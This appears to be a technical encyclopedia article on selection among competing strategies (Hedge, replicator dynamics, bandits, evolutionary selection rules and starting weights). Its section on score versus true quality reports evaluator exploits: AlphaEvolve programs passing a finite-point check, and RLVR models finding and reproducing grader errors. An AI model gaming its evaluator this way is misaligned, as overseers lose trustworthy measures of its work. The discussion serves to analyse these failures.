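# Competition between strategies in learning systems: starting weights, pruning and the failures of selection

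## What competition-based selection is

Competition-based selection is a family of learning methods in which a system keeps several candidate ways of doing a task, scores them, and shifts influence toward the ones that score well. The candidates can be forecasting rules, computer programs, neural networks in training, or recurring habits of reasoning inside a single language model. Each candidate is called a *strategy*, and the strategies that compete with one another form a *population*. A strategy's *weight* is its share of the population's influence, copies or probability, so the weights in a population sum to one. The methods were developed in statistics, game theory, population biology and several areas of computer science, but they use nearly the same arithmetic.

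### The selection loop

A run begins with a set of strategies, each given an *initial weight* before there is any evidence about it. The system acts on one strategy or tests several side by side. An *evaluator*, such as a test suite, a simulator, a trained judge or an opponent, turns each result into a number called the *score*. Weight then moves from low-scoring strategies to high-scoring ones, and the *selection pressure* is how strongly a difference in score turns into a difference in weight. Occasionally the system also removes a weak strategy so that it cannot regain weight by itself, which is called *pruning*. Many systems replace it with a new strategy, most often an altered copy of one that has done well. Then the cycle repeats.

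Real systems leave out some steps and elaborate others. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), systems that use a language model to improve programs share a four-stage loop: a database stores the population, the system picks one or more parents from it, the model writes a modified program, and the evaluator scores it before it joins the database. The loop stops when it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs.

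### Three rounds by hand

Take three strategies, A, B and C, each with a weight of one third. After every round the system multiplies each weight by the exponential of a learning rate times the score, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. This is Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, which *On incremental deployability* (2018) writes in essentially this form:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ · exp(η·sᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(η·sⱼ)

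Here wᵢ is the weight of strategy i, sᵢ is its score in the round, η is the learning rate, and wᵢ′ is the new weight. The example below shows three rounds with a learning rate of 1 and invented scores.

| Round | Score A | Score B | Score C | New weight A | New weight B | New weight C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.457 | 0.338 | 0.205 |
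| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.351 | 0.474 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.295 | 0.486 | 0.219 |

In the first round, multiplying A's weight of one third by exp(0.9), which is 2.46, gives 0.820, while B and C get 0.607 and 0.368. Dividing each by their total, 1.796, gives the new weights.

C had the best score in the third round but still finished last. When strategies start with equal weights, their final weights depend only on their total scores, regardless of the order in which the scores arrive. The totals are 1.6 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.3 for C. A strategy can also lose weight after a middling score. A scored 0.5 in the third round, and its weight shrank because the population's average score was higher.

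The learning rate sets the selection pressure. If it were 5 instead of 1, A would hold 0.81 of the weight after one round, and B would hold 0.91 after the third. Even then, no weight would reach zero. *On incremental deployability* shows that if every weight starts above zero, the rule keeps them all above zero for any finite number of rounds. Pruning is therefore a separate decision, and it carries a risk. A designer who pruned C after round two, when it had the lowest weight, would have missed its later 0.9.

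### Weights on a list, copies in a population, probability in a model

The worked example uses the simplest setting, a fixed list to which no strategies are added. Each strategy's weight is the fraction of a budget it receives, or the chance that the learner follows it in the next round. A strategy wins by building up a better total than the others. Pruning means deleting a strategy from the list, usually to avoid the work of testing it. The usual measure of such a learner is *regret*, which is how much less it earned than one fixed strategy would have earned over the same rounds. Hedge-type updates have a proven upper bound on regret.

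In a breeding population the strategies exist as copies, and the copies reproduce with variation. Weight is then a head count. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, describe the asexual case, in which every offspring is an exact copy of one parent and *fitness* is the expected number of offspring. The share of a type in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. In their numerical example the average is 1.005, so a type with a tenth of the population and a fitness of 1.5 would rise to about 0.149. (More generally, fitness is the rate at which a strategy gains weight, usually some function of its score.)

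Engineers often replace this smooth growth with abrupt copying. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 reinforcement-learning agents in parallel. In one version of their method, an agent in the bottom 20% of the ranking replaces its parameters with those of a random agent from the top 20%, so a low-ranking agent's line can end in one step. It also copies that agent's training settings, such as the learning rate, and then multiplies each by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.

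In a population of programs, a program's weight is the chance that the system picks it as a parent, since a program can sit in the database unused for a long time. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval algorithms, picks parents in one of three ways, chosen at random each time: uniformly from a subpopulation, from an archive of the best programs, or in proportion to performance. The uniform draw gives weak programs a chance of offspring that they would not have under a strict ranking. Pruning in such a system means removing a program from the database.

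In the remaining setting, the strategies are the recurring ways in which a single language model answers the same question, and the model's probability is divided among them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call these "reasoning modes" and analyse what happens to them under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can mark. The model writes a batch of answers to one prompt, the program scores them, and a training step makes the answers that scored above the batch average more likely. The weight of a mode is the probability that the model answers in that way, and a mode wins when its weight increases.

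Something close to pruning can happen without anyone intending it. If a mode becomes so rare that it no longer appears in the batch, it receives no score that could raise its probability. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a mode that starts with zero probability can never gain any.

These last two settings are easy to confuse because both involve a language model, and because engineers also call a neural network's numerical parameters "weights". AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, is a breeding population. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve runs its whole search without training the language model on the problem at hand. The model proposes edits, but only the population of programs changes. In RLVR, the model itself changes. The same paper mentions that TTT-Discover does adapt the model's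 parameters to a specific problem, so designers can cross the boundary between the two settings.

### The replicator equation

One equation describes the core of all three settings, exactly in some cases and loosely in others. In words: the share of a strategy grows in proportion to that share times the excess of its fitness over the population average. In symbols:

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ·fⱼ

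This is the *replicator equation*. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 for animal populations, where fᵢ depends on which other types an animal is likely to meet. Sorin (2020), in *Replicator dynamics*, also gives a version for one learner in an unknown environment, where fᵢ is the payoff that option i would bring at that moment. In the solution of that version, an option's weight at time t is its initial weight times the exponential of its accumulated payoff, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This is the continuous-time form of the Hedge update.

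The Hedge update also approximates the replicator equation when the learning rate is small. In that case exp(η·s) is close to 1 + η·s, and putting this into the Hedge formula gives a change in weight of about η · wᵢ · (sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the weighted average score. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) derives its step-by-step replicator rule through a similar linear approximation. In round one of the example, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise A's weight by 0.0123, and the equation predicts 0.0122. The approximation is rough at the learning rate of 1 used in the table, where the equation predicts a gain of 0.022 for B but the actual gain was 0.005.

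The parallel with evolution is more literal in some systems than in others. Meir and Parkes report that asexual reproduction coincides with a multiplicative-weights update by a single player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats a type's share of a population and a policy's probability of an action as the same number. It cites a theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that, over any finite period, one simple learning rule converges to the replicator equation as its steps shrink.

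The replicator equation fits language models less closely. Rad and colleagues study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method. With only two kinds of answer, good and bad, and a probability p of a bad one, the plain replicator equation has the factor p(1−p), while theirs has the square of that factor. The same gap in fitness therefore moves probability much more slowly than in the plain equation when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad. Their term "replicator-style" is more accurate than "replicator" would be.

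The equation also leaves out three things that matter in practice. The first is chance, which also changes the weights in a finite population, an effect known as *drift*. Jaderberg and colleagues saw agents that had been lucky in exploring their environment spread quickly to other members of the population. They counted this as a benefit, since the others inherited what the lucky agent had found. In other circumstances, the same copying can spread a strategy that scored well in a test only by luck.

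The replicator equation also cannot introduce new strategies, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Introducing them requires an extra term. Garrido-Merchán describes such a term for a learning rule that keeps a constant amount of random exploration. The rule's limiting equation contains the replicator term and a second term that acts like mutation, pushing the weights back toward equality.

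The last omission is error in the score. The fitness fᵢ is the score the evaluator assigns, and the mathematics is the same whether or not that score is correct.

### A short history

The oldest strand is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner sees only the score of the option it picked. William Thompson posed a version of it in 1933 with medical treatments in mind. John Holland's classifier systems, from the late 1970s, made if-then rules compete within a single program. Each rule had a strength that rose with reward, and the program made new rules from the strong ones.

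Sorin traces the exponential update on a fixed list to Vladimir Vovk in 1990. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted-majority algorithm, published in 1994, lets predictors vote and reduces the weight of those that err. Hedge followed in 1997 and generalizes the weighted-majority algorithm, as *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) notes. Population-based training applied selection to whole neural networks in 2017.

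Serious work on program search by language models began in 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, evolves whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

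It is less clear how much of that success comes from competition itself. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that such systems sometimes clearly beat simpler methods, such as drawing many independent samples from the model, but that the advantage depends heavily on the task design, the starting programs, the evaluator and the choice of model.

### Score and true quality

Selection acts on the score, which can differ from a strategy's *true quality*, meaning how well it does what the designers intended. True quality is often hard or impossible to compute. *RankEvolve* provides an ordinary example of this gap. Its evaluator measures how many relevant documents a program finds, how well it orders them and how long it takes. The fitness score is 0.8 times the first measure plus 0.2 times the second. Running time is not in the formula, so a slower program is not penalized,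 even if its eventual users would prefer a faster one.

Jaderberg and colleagues selected among a population of image generators using one automatic measure of image quality and reported results on a related one, because they expected that selecting directly on the reported measure could overfit it. The measure used for selection rose from 6.39 for their best baseline to 6.80, and the reported one rose from 6.45 to 6.89. The gain on the reported measure is decent evidence that the generators had improved, since it wasn't used for selection, though it is itself a stand-in for what people see in the pictures.

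Selection can also favor an *exploit*, a strategy that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind in their runs of AlphaEvolve. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check that only at a finite set of points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes the check and may score better than any legitimate answer.

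The update rule increases the weight of an exploit just as it does for any other high-scoring strategy. If the worked example also included a strategy D that scored 1.0 in every round but did nothing useful, and all four strategies started with a weight of 0.25, D would hold 0.54 of the weight after three rounds. B, the best of the others, would hold 0.22.

An evaluator's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage its errors do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty marking in RLVR, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the evaluator errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The studies differ too much in models and budgets for the survey to compare effect sizes, but the conclusion is consistent with how selection works. Random errors mostly slow learning, while an error that one strategy reliably triggers adds to that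 strategy's score in every round, and the gains compound.

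## How a win changes a strategy's weight

The same scores can produce very different weights, depending on the rule that converts scores into weights. Hedge increases a strategy's weight exponentially with its score. Some breeding populations copy a strategy in proportion to its score, and others copy whichever strategy ranks highest, however small the margin. This section starts with Hedge because there is a proven limit on how much a learner can lose by following it.

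### The Hedge guarantee

Suppose a learner has N strategies with initial weights pᵢ, and every score lies between 0 and 1. In each of T rounds the learner picks a strategy at random according to the current weights, and then sees the scores of all N. Write Sᵢ for the total score of strategy i and L for the learner's expected total. For every strategy i,

Sᵢ − L ≤ ln(1/pᵢ)/η + ηT/8

The left side is the regret against strategy i. The proof follows a single number, the *potential* Φ, which is the sum of all the weights before rescaling:

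Φ = Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(η·Sᵢ)

Before the first round every total is zero, so Φ = 1. After the last round, Φ is at least as large as any one of its terms, which gives

ln Φ ≥ η·Sᵢ − ln(1/pᵢ)

The learner's own score also limits how fast Φ can grow. A single round multiplies it by Σᵢ wᵢ·exp(η·sᵢ). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities confined to an interval, puts the logarithm of that factor at no more than η·s̄ + η²/8, where s̄ is the average score under the current weights and therefore the learner's expected score for the round. Over T rounds,

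ln Φ ≤ η·L + η²T/8

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the bound.

In the three-round example with strategies A, B and C, the regret bound is ln 3 + 3/8, or about 1.47. The learner's expected total is 1.62 and B's total is 2.1, so the actual regret is 0.48. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst sequence of scores any environment could produce. *The Multiplicative Weights Update method*, which gives a similar potential argument, notes that the proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from. They may be correlated, and an opponent who can see the current weights may even choose them. Regret is measured only against the N strategies on the list, so if all of them are poor, a learner with low regret is poor too.

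### What the learning rate trades off

The first term, ln(1/pᵢ)/η, is the added loss from having to move weight away from where it started. It shrinks as the learning rate rises and is larger for a strategy with a small initial weight, which matters for strategies whose advantage appears late. The second term, ηT/8, is the added loss from reacting to scores that later rounds may reverse, and it grows with the learning rate.

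The excess that the proof bounds by η²/8 is close to η²/8 only when half the weight is on strategies that score 1 and half is on strategies that score 0. If all strategies score the same, the excess is zero. It therefore builds up only in rounds where strategies with substantial weight receive different scores.

With ten equally weighted strategies and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 127 at a learning rate of 1 and about 232 at 0.01, and the best rate lies between them. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states that with equal initial weights and a tuned learning rate of η = √(8·ln N/T), the regret is at most √((T/2)·ln N). For ten strategies, the tuned rate is 0.136 and the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. With a thousand strategies, the bound rises only to 59, because it depends on N only through ln N.

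This choice of η requires knowing T in advance, but a learner that doesn't know T can lower the learning rate as it goes. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a rate of 2·√(ln N/t) in round t keeps the regret below √(T·ln N) for every T, which is about 1.4 times the bound for a known T. The same paper notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T·ln N) rate in the worst case. Easier cases allow smaller bounds. A short proof in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a cruder inequality, so the second term becomes η times the sum over rounds of the average squared score. When most scores are close to zero, that sum can be much smaller than T/8.

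In one setting, the second term disappears. Van der Hoeven (2021), in *The many faces of online learning*, observes that exponential weighting with a learning rate of 1 becomes Bayes' rule when a strategy's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The exponential of that score is the probability itself, so the update multiplies each strategy's initial weight by that probability. If the learner forecasts with the weighted average of the strategies' probabilities, its regret against strategy i never exceeds ln(1/pᵢ), however long the run.

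### When only the tried strategy gets a score

Hedge needs a score for every strategy in every round, including those the learner did not follow. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of an investor, who can look up the day's price of every stock, bought or not. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the score of the strategy it tried, which is called *bandit feedback*. Most tests of strategies that are expensive to run give only this feedback.

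The standard remedy is an algorithm called EXP3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation. It runs the Hedge update on estimated scores:

ŝᵢ = sᵢ/wᵢ if the learner tried strategy i, and 0 if it did not

The division compensates for how rarely the learner tries a strategy. It tries strategy i with probability wᵢ, so the average estimate is wᵢ · (sᵢ/wᵢ) = sᵢ, the true score. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an expected regret of order √(N·T·ln N) for this method. According to *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018), regret is larger by a factor of √N with bandit feedback than when the learner sees every score. The number of strategies matters much more than under Hedge because each one needs its own trials.

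The estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Their variance is sᵢ²·(1/wᵢ − 1), which grows without limit as the weight falls toward zero. For example, a strategy with a weight of 0.01 and a steady score of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0 in about 99 rounds out of 100 and an estimate of 50 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single estimate of 50 multiplies the strategy's weight by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling.

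Many versions of EXP3 reduce this effect by using losses (one minus the score) instead of scores. A rare trial can then only lower a strategy's weight, and the weight recovers as the other strategies accumulate losses. The bound in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* applies to this version and doesn't require forced exploration.

But that bound applies to the average over many runs, and a designer usually has only one run. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2019) proves that, for a class of algorithms including EXP3 without added exploration, the variance of the regret can grow with the square of the number of rounds. The standard deviation is then proportional to the number of rounds, as is the largest possible regret. The average regret can still be low, because runs in which the learner beats every fixed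 strategy offset runs in which it falls far behind the best one.

For this reason, practical versions keep some exploration. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes the direct method, which is to ignore the weights and pick uniformly at random with probability √(N·ln N/T), where N is the number of strategies and T the number of rounds. With ten strategies, these random picks take up 15% of a run of 1,000 rounds, but only 1.5% of a run of 100,000. They also guarantee every strategy a minimum chance of being tried, which limits how large any estimate can get.

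EXP3-IX gets a similar effect without extra trials. It adds a small constant β to the probability in the denominator, so no estimate can exceed 1/β. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) explains that this introduces some bias but gives a regret bound that holds with high probability. Another variant, EXP3.P, combines forced exploration with a bonus term in the estimates. For ten strategies and 100,000 rounds, the version of its guarantee in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) puts regret below about 0.098 per round with 95% probability. With full feedback, Hedge's expected regret over the same run is at most 0.0034 per round. Hedge's bound covers only expected regret, so the two guarantees aren't equivalent, but the gap gives an idea of how much harder bandit feedback is.

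Designers sometimes apply the Hedge bound to systems that don't meet its conditions. *PRISM* (Mishra, 2026) describes a memory system for groups of AI agents in which several ways of retrieving stored memories compete. After each use, the system multiplies the weight of the retrieval strategy it used by exp(η·r), where r is the reward, and leaves the other weights unchanged. It does not divide the reward by the probability of trying that strategy. Mishra cites the Hedge theorem for the regret, but that theorem assumes a reward for every strategy in every round.

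Without the division, a strategy can gain weight faster than a better one because the system tries it more often. Suppose one retrieval strategy has a weight of 0.9 and always earns 0.5, while a better one has a weight of 0.1 and always earns 0.9. The logarithm of the first strategy's weight grows by an average of 0.45η per round, and that of the second by only 0.09η. The worse strategy pulls further ahead, and the system may eventually stop trying the better one.

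### Copying by score, by rank and by contest

Evolutionary algorithms usually keep the population at a fixed size and fill each new generation with copies of members of the old one, which mutation then alters. *Fitness-proportional selection* picks each parent with a probability proportional to its score. This is the asexual copying that Meir and Parkes describe, with the score as the fitness, so a strategy's growth depends on the ratio of its score to the population's average. A strategy that scores 1.5 when the average is 1.0 grows by half in a generation. If the designer adds 10 to every score, it grows by less than 5%.

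*Rank selection* avoids this by sorting the population and assigning copies by position. In the strongest linear version, the best strategy gets two copies on average, the median gets one and the worst gets none. *Tournament selection* draws s strategies at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until the new generation is full. *Truncation selection* keeps a fixed top fraction and gives every survivor the same number of copies. Population-based training is a partial form of truncation in which the bottom 20% copy the top 20%.

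A common measure of selection pressure is the *takeover time*. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of iterations until copies of the best strategy fill the population, starting from a single copy and under selection alone. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and derived approximate formulas for several selection rules.

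Their derivation for tournaments is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not the best strategy. A tournament produces a copy of something other than the best only if all s entrants come from that share, so one generation turns Q into Qˢ, and t generations turn it into Q raised to the power sᵗ. Q starts at 1 − 1/N, where N is now the population size, and takeover is nearly complete when it reaches 1/N. Solving for t gives

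t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N)/ln s

For N = 1,000 the numerator is 8.84. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 13 generations for tournaments of two, and dividing by ln 7 gives about 4.5 for tournaments of seven. The table compares these results with those for the other rules. Its formulas come from Goldberg and Deb, except the one for truncation, ln N/ln(N/μ) with μ survivors, which comes from the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing*.

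| Rule, for a population of 1,000 | Growth of the best strategy per generation while rare | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2 at first, then falling toward 1 | about 6,900 |
| Linear ranking (strongest version) | 2 | 13 |
| Tournament, s = 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Tournament, s = 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Truncation, top 20% survive | 5 | 4.3 |

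Fitness-proportional selection starts as fast as a tournament of two and then nearly stalls, because the average score rises toward the best score as poor strategies disappear. After ten generations the average in this example is 11/12, so the best strategy's weight grows by only 9% per generation. Its closest rivals score almost as well.

Hedge behaves similarly. Its update is fitness-proportional selection with exp(η·s) as the fitness, a case for which Goldberg and Deb derive a takeover time of about N·ln N/η. Adding 10 to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so added constants do not affect the relative weights. However, the exponential does not help to separate strategies whose scores are nearly equal.

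Rank, tournament and truncation selection maintain selection pressure by ignoring the size of score differences, so a lead of 0.001 counts for as much as a lead of 0.5. This is useful when the scale of the score is arbitrary, but a tiny difference caused by noise can lead to a takeover. Goldberg and Deb prove that linear ranking and tournaments of two are identical in expectation, so they have the same takeover time. Tournaments are easier to run in parallel because each one needs only the scores of its own entrants. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg describe how the designer can adjust the selection pressure by changing the number of entrants.

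Faster takeover is not necessarily better. Goldberg and Deb also analyse Genitor, an algorithm that replaces one member of the population at a time, always the worst, and find that its best strategy can grow more than sevenfold per generation. They think this growth explains Genitor's reported results and why it needed large or multiple populations to avoid settling too early on a mediocre answer. They say there is still no general answer to how strong selection should be.

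The formulas also leave out chance. If a tournament system draws its entrants independently, the single best strategy may never be drawn in the first generation and so disappear. The probability of this is about e⁻ˢ for tournaments of size s, which is 13.5% for tournaments of two and 0.1% for tournaments of seven. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies this kind of drift under proportional, ranking and tournament selection.

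### Adding scores and multiplying them

Over many rounds, Hedge and fitness-proportional selection remember different things about a strategy. With s₁, s₂ and so on as its successive scores, its weight before rescaling is

- under Hedge: pᵢ · exp(η·(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T))
- under fitness-proportional selection: pᵢ · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_T)

Proportional reproduction multiplies a strategy's scores across rounds, so a single score of zero eliminates the strategy. Under Hedge, which adds the scores, the strategy only misses one round's gain.

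The two rules can even favor different strategies. Suppose one strategy's numbers multiply by either 1.6 or 0.5 in each generation, with equal chance, while a rival's numbers never change. The first strategy has a mean growth factor of 1.05, so over a long run its total score will usually be higher, and Hedge will come to give it more weight. Under reproduction, though, one good generation and one bad one together multiply its numbers by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. After 50 of each, it has about 0.0014% of its original numbers.

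Averaged over all possible histories, the strategy does grow, reaching about 131 times its starting size after 100 generations. But fewer than 3% of histories end above the starting size, and a few enormous outcomes among them produce that average. Long-run growth depends on the mean of the logarithm of the growth factor, which here is −0.11 per generation, so almost every actual population of this kind shrinks toward nothing.

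This assumes that all copies have their good and bad generations at the same time. If each copy's luck is independent, about half of a large population multiplies by 1.6 and half by 0.5 in each generation, so the whole population grows by about 5%.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use this distinction to model selection among copies of an AI agent. In each generation, the environment rewards the same action for every copy, either completing a task or obeying a rule of conduct. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. In their main example, the environment rewards completing the task 80% of the time.

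An individual copy does best by always choosing the task. A group of copies that all do so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The group with the highest long-run growth sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If every successful copy leaves two offspring, the figures are:

| Share of copies choosing the task | Mean growth factor in one generation | Long-run growth factor per generation |
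|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 0 (extinction) |

The ranking by mean growth is the reverse of the ranking by long-run growth. When a group's split differs from the environment's reward frequencies, the group loses long-run growth equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies and the split. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

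The exact 80/20 answer depends on strong assumptions, which Brennan and colleagues relax in an appendix. If the rewarded action is common to all copies in only half the generations and independent across copies in the rest, the best share for the task rises to 0.88, and if it is common in only a tenth, to 0.97. If luck is always shared but a copy that wrongly chooses the task still leaves a tenth of the usual offspring, the best share is 0.889. Matching the reward frequency is therefore best only in a special case, but putting every copy on one action is still dangerous whenever shared bad luck can eliminate all of them.

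In the same model, suppose the population contains many groups, each with its own fixed split f, and no copy ever learns. After n generations, k of which rewarded the task, each group's size has been multiplied by a factor common to all groups and by fᵏ·(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the probability that a forecaster who always predicted f would have given to the observed sequence. Selection between the groups is therefore Bayesian updating, with their initial shares of the population as the prior. If those shares are spread evenly over all splits, the population's regret, measured as the shortfall in the logarithm of its total growth compared with the best fixed split, is at most ln(n + 1) for any sequence. Over 1,000 generations, that limit is 6.9 in total.

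### When fitness is log-evidence

If selection can work as Bayesian updating, a designer might use the logarithm of evidence as fitness from the outset. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, show that one way of doing this has a drastic effect. They study an agent that plans a move in a two-player game by updating both its own intended strategy and its prediction of the opponent's. The replicator equation governs the updates, and only the definition of fitness changes. With Aᵢₖ as the payoff of strategy i against the opponent's action k, and yₖ as the predicted probability of that action, the two versions are

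- expected payoff: fᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ · yₖ
- log-evidence: fᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ · ln yₖ

A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it has a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Under expected payoff, its weight grows and the combined weight of the others shrinks. Under log-evidence, its weight falls to zero if every action starts with positive probability. This follows because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so larger payoffs produce a more negative fitness.

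Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 2/3, defection has the higher expected payoff, 3.67 versus 2. But cooperation has the higher log-evidence fitness, −1.22 versus −3.13, so it gains weight. In the Harmony game, however, where cooperation is the dominant strategy, the same rule leads both players to defect. Behavior is broadly the same under both definitions of fitness in games without a dominant strategy, such as coordination games and Matching Pennies.

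The reversal comes from treating payoffs as counts of events that a strategy predicts. A strategy with a higher payoff then predicts more events, which makes its prediction less probable. Taking logarithms alone would not cause the reversal, because ln 3.67 is greater than ln 2, so defection would still rank first by the logarithm of its expected payoff.

It also depends on a detail of that interpretation, because the model omits a coefficient from the full formula for the probability of a set of counts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that cooperation still has the higher fitness everywhere in the example above when the coefficient is restored. But if the designer first adds 20 to every payoff, which changes nothing under either original definition, defection again has the higher fitness for some predictions of what the opponent will do.

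## How starting weights decide which strategies can win

Under Hedge, starting with more weight than a rival is equivalent to having already scored some extra points. A better strategy that starts with less weight can catch up if the run lasts long enough, and the update rule determines how long that takes.

### The time to overtake a leader

Suppose the leader has weight q, a challenger has a smaller weight p, and the challenger scores δ more than the leader in an average round. Rescaling affects both weights equally, so each round multiplies the ratio of the challenger's weight to the leader's by exp(η·δ). After t rounds the ratio is (p/q)·exp(η·δ·t), and it reaches 1 when

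t = ln(q/p)/(η·δ)

With q = 0.9, p = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.2, the challenger needs about 340 rounds. If it starts at 0.01, it needs about 225. Each tenfold change in the starting weight changes the time by about 115 rounds. Doubling the advantage halves the time. Getting the same reduction from the starting weight alone would require raising p from 0.001 to 0.03.

Niiyama, Furuhata and colleagues (2019), in *Lotka-Volterra Competition Mechanism Embedded in a Decision-Making Method*, derive a similar formula for a bandit rule whose average behavior follows the replicator equation. The formula gives the number of plays a learner needs, starting with equal weight on every option, to pick the best option 95% of the time. In an example where the best option has an average reward of 0.6, the others have 0.2, and the step size is 0.005, it gives about 2,570 plays for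 10 options and 4,930 for 1,000. Their simulations agree well with the formula, although it assumes a small step size and treats all the inferior options as one average option.

A strategy with a smaller advantage takes longer to win, but the learner also loses less in each round before it does. If there are only two strategies and the learning rate is small, the learner's total shortfall against the better one approaches ln(1/p)/η, regardless of the size of the advantage. For a starting weight of p = 0.001 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, that is 69 points. This is the first term of the Hedge bound.

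### Low weight and zero weight

As p approaches zero, the overtaking time grows without limit, but only logarithmically. In the example above, a strategy with a starting weight of one in a million needs about 690 rounds. A strategy that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever its score, because the update multiplies its current weight.

In practice every run ends, so a strategy that would overtake the leader too late can lose as completely as one that was never on the list. To overtake within T rounds, the challenger must start with a weight above q·exp(−η·δ·T). For a run of 300 rounds in the example, the threshold is 0.0022. By the end of that run, the challenger that started at 0.001 would have scored 60 points more than the leader but would still have less than half its weight. A designer who kept only the heaviest strategy would then discard the better one.

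Comparing average scores instead of weights would avoid this mistake, because the scores don't include the starting weights. This works only if the system has tested both strategies, and a rare one may go untested or disappear by chance. RLVR has a related problem because GRPO tends to favor whichever correct answer was most probable at the start.

### Four ways to set the weights

The simplest choice is a uniform weight of 1/N for each of N strategies. A designer can also set the weights by *description length*, by results from earlier tasks, or by guessing. The table compares the starting penalty, ln(1/p)/η, for 100 strategies and a learning rate of 0.1.

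| Initial weights | Cost when they suit the best strategy | Cost when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46 | 46 |
| Description length | 35 (5 bits) | 208 (30 bits) |
| Carried over from an earlier run | near 0 (clear leader in that run) | about 100 (100 points behind in that run) |
| Guess, with 90% on one strategy | 1 | 69 |

Uniform weights favour ideas that the designer listed in many versions. If 90 of the 100 strategies are near-copies of one idea, that idea starts with a weight of 0.9 and a lone rival with 0.01. Like the second challenger above, the rival then needs 225 rounds to overtake the whole family. Van der Hoeven gives a bound for general starting weights that has the same implication. When several strategies are equally good, the starting penalty depends on their combined weight.

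Equal starting weights do not always give the smallest worst-case loss. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, spreading the starting shares evenly over all splits between the two actions limits regret to 6.9 over 1,000 generations. The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster, one of van der Hoeven's examples, puts more starting weight on splits close to 0 and 1. It limits regret to ln(2√n) over n generations, which is 4.1 over 1,000.

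Weighting by description length gives a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ to a strategy whose description is ℓ bits long. These weights sum to at most one if no description is the beginning of another. They can cover an infinite list, which uniform weights can't, and they keep simple strategies from losing nearly all their weight to countless complicated ones. But each extra bit delays a strategy by about 35 rounds at the learning rate and advantage used above, so a good program that needs 100 more bits than the leader would take almost 3,500 rounds to catch up. Length also depends on the language, since a procedure that is long in one can be a single library call in another.

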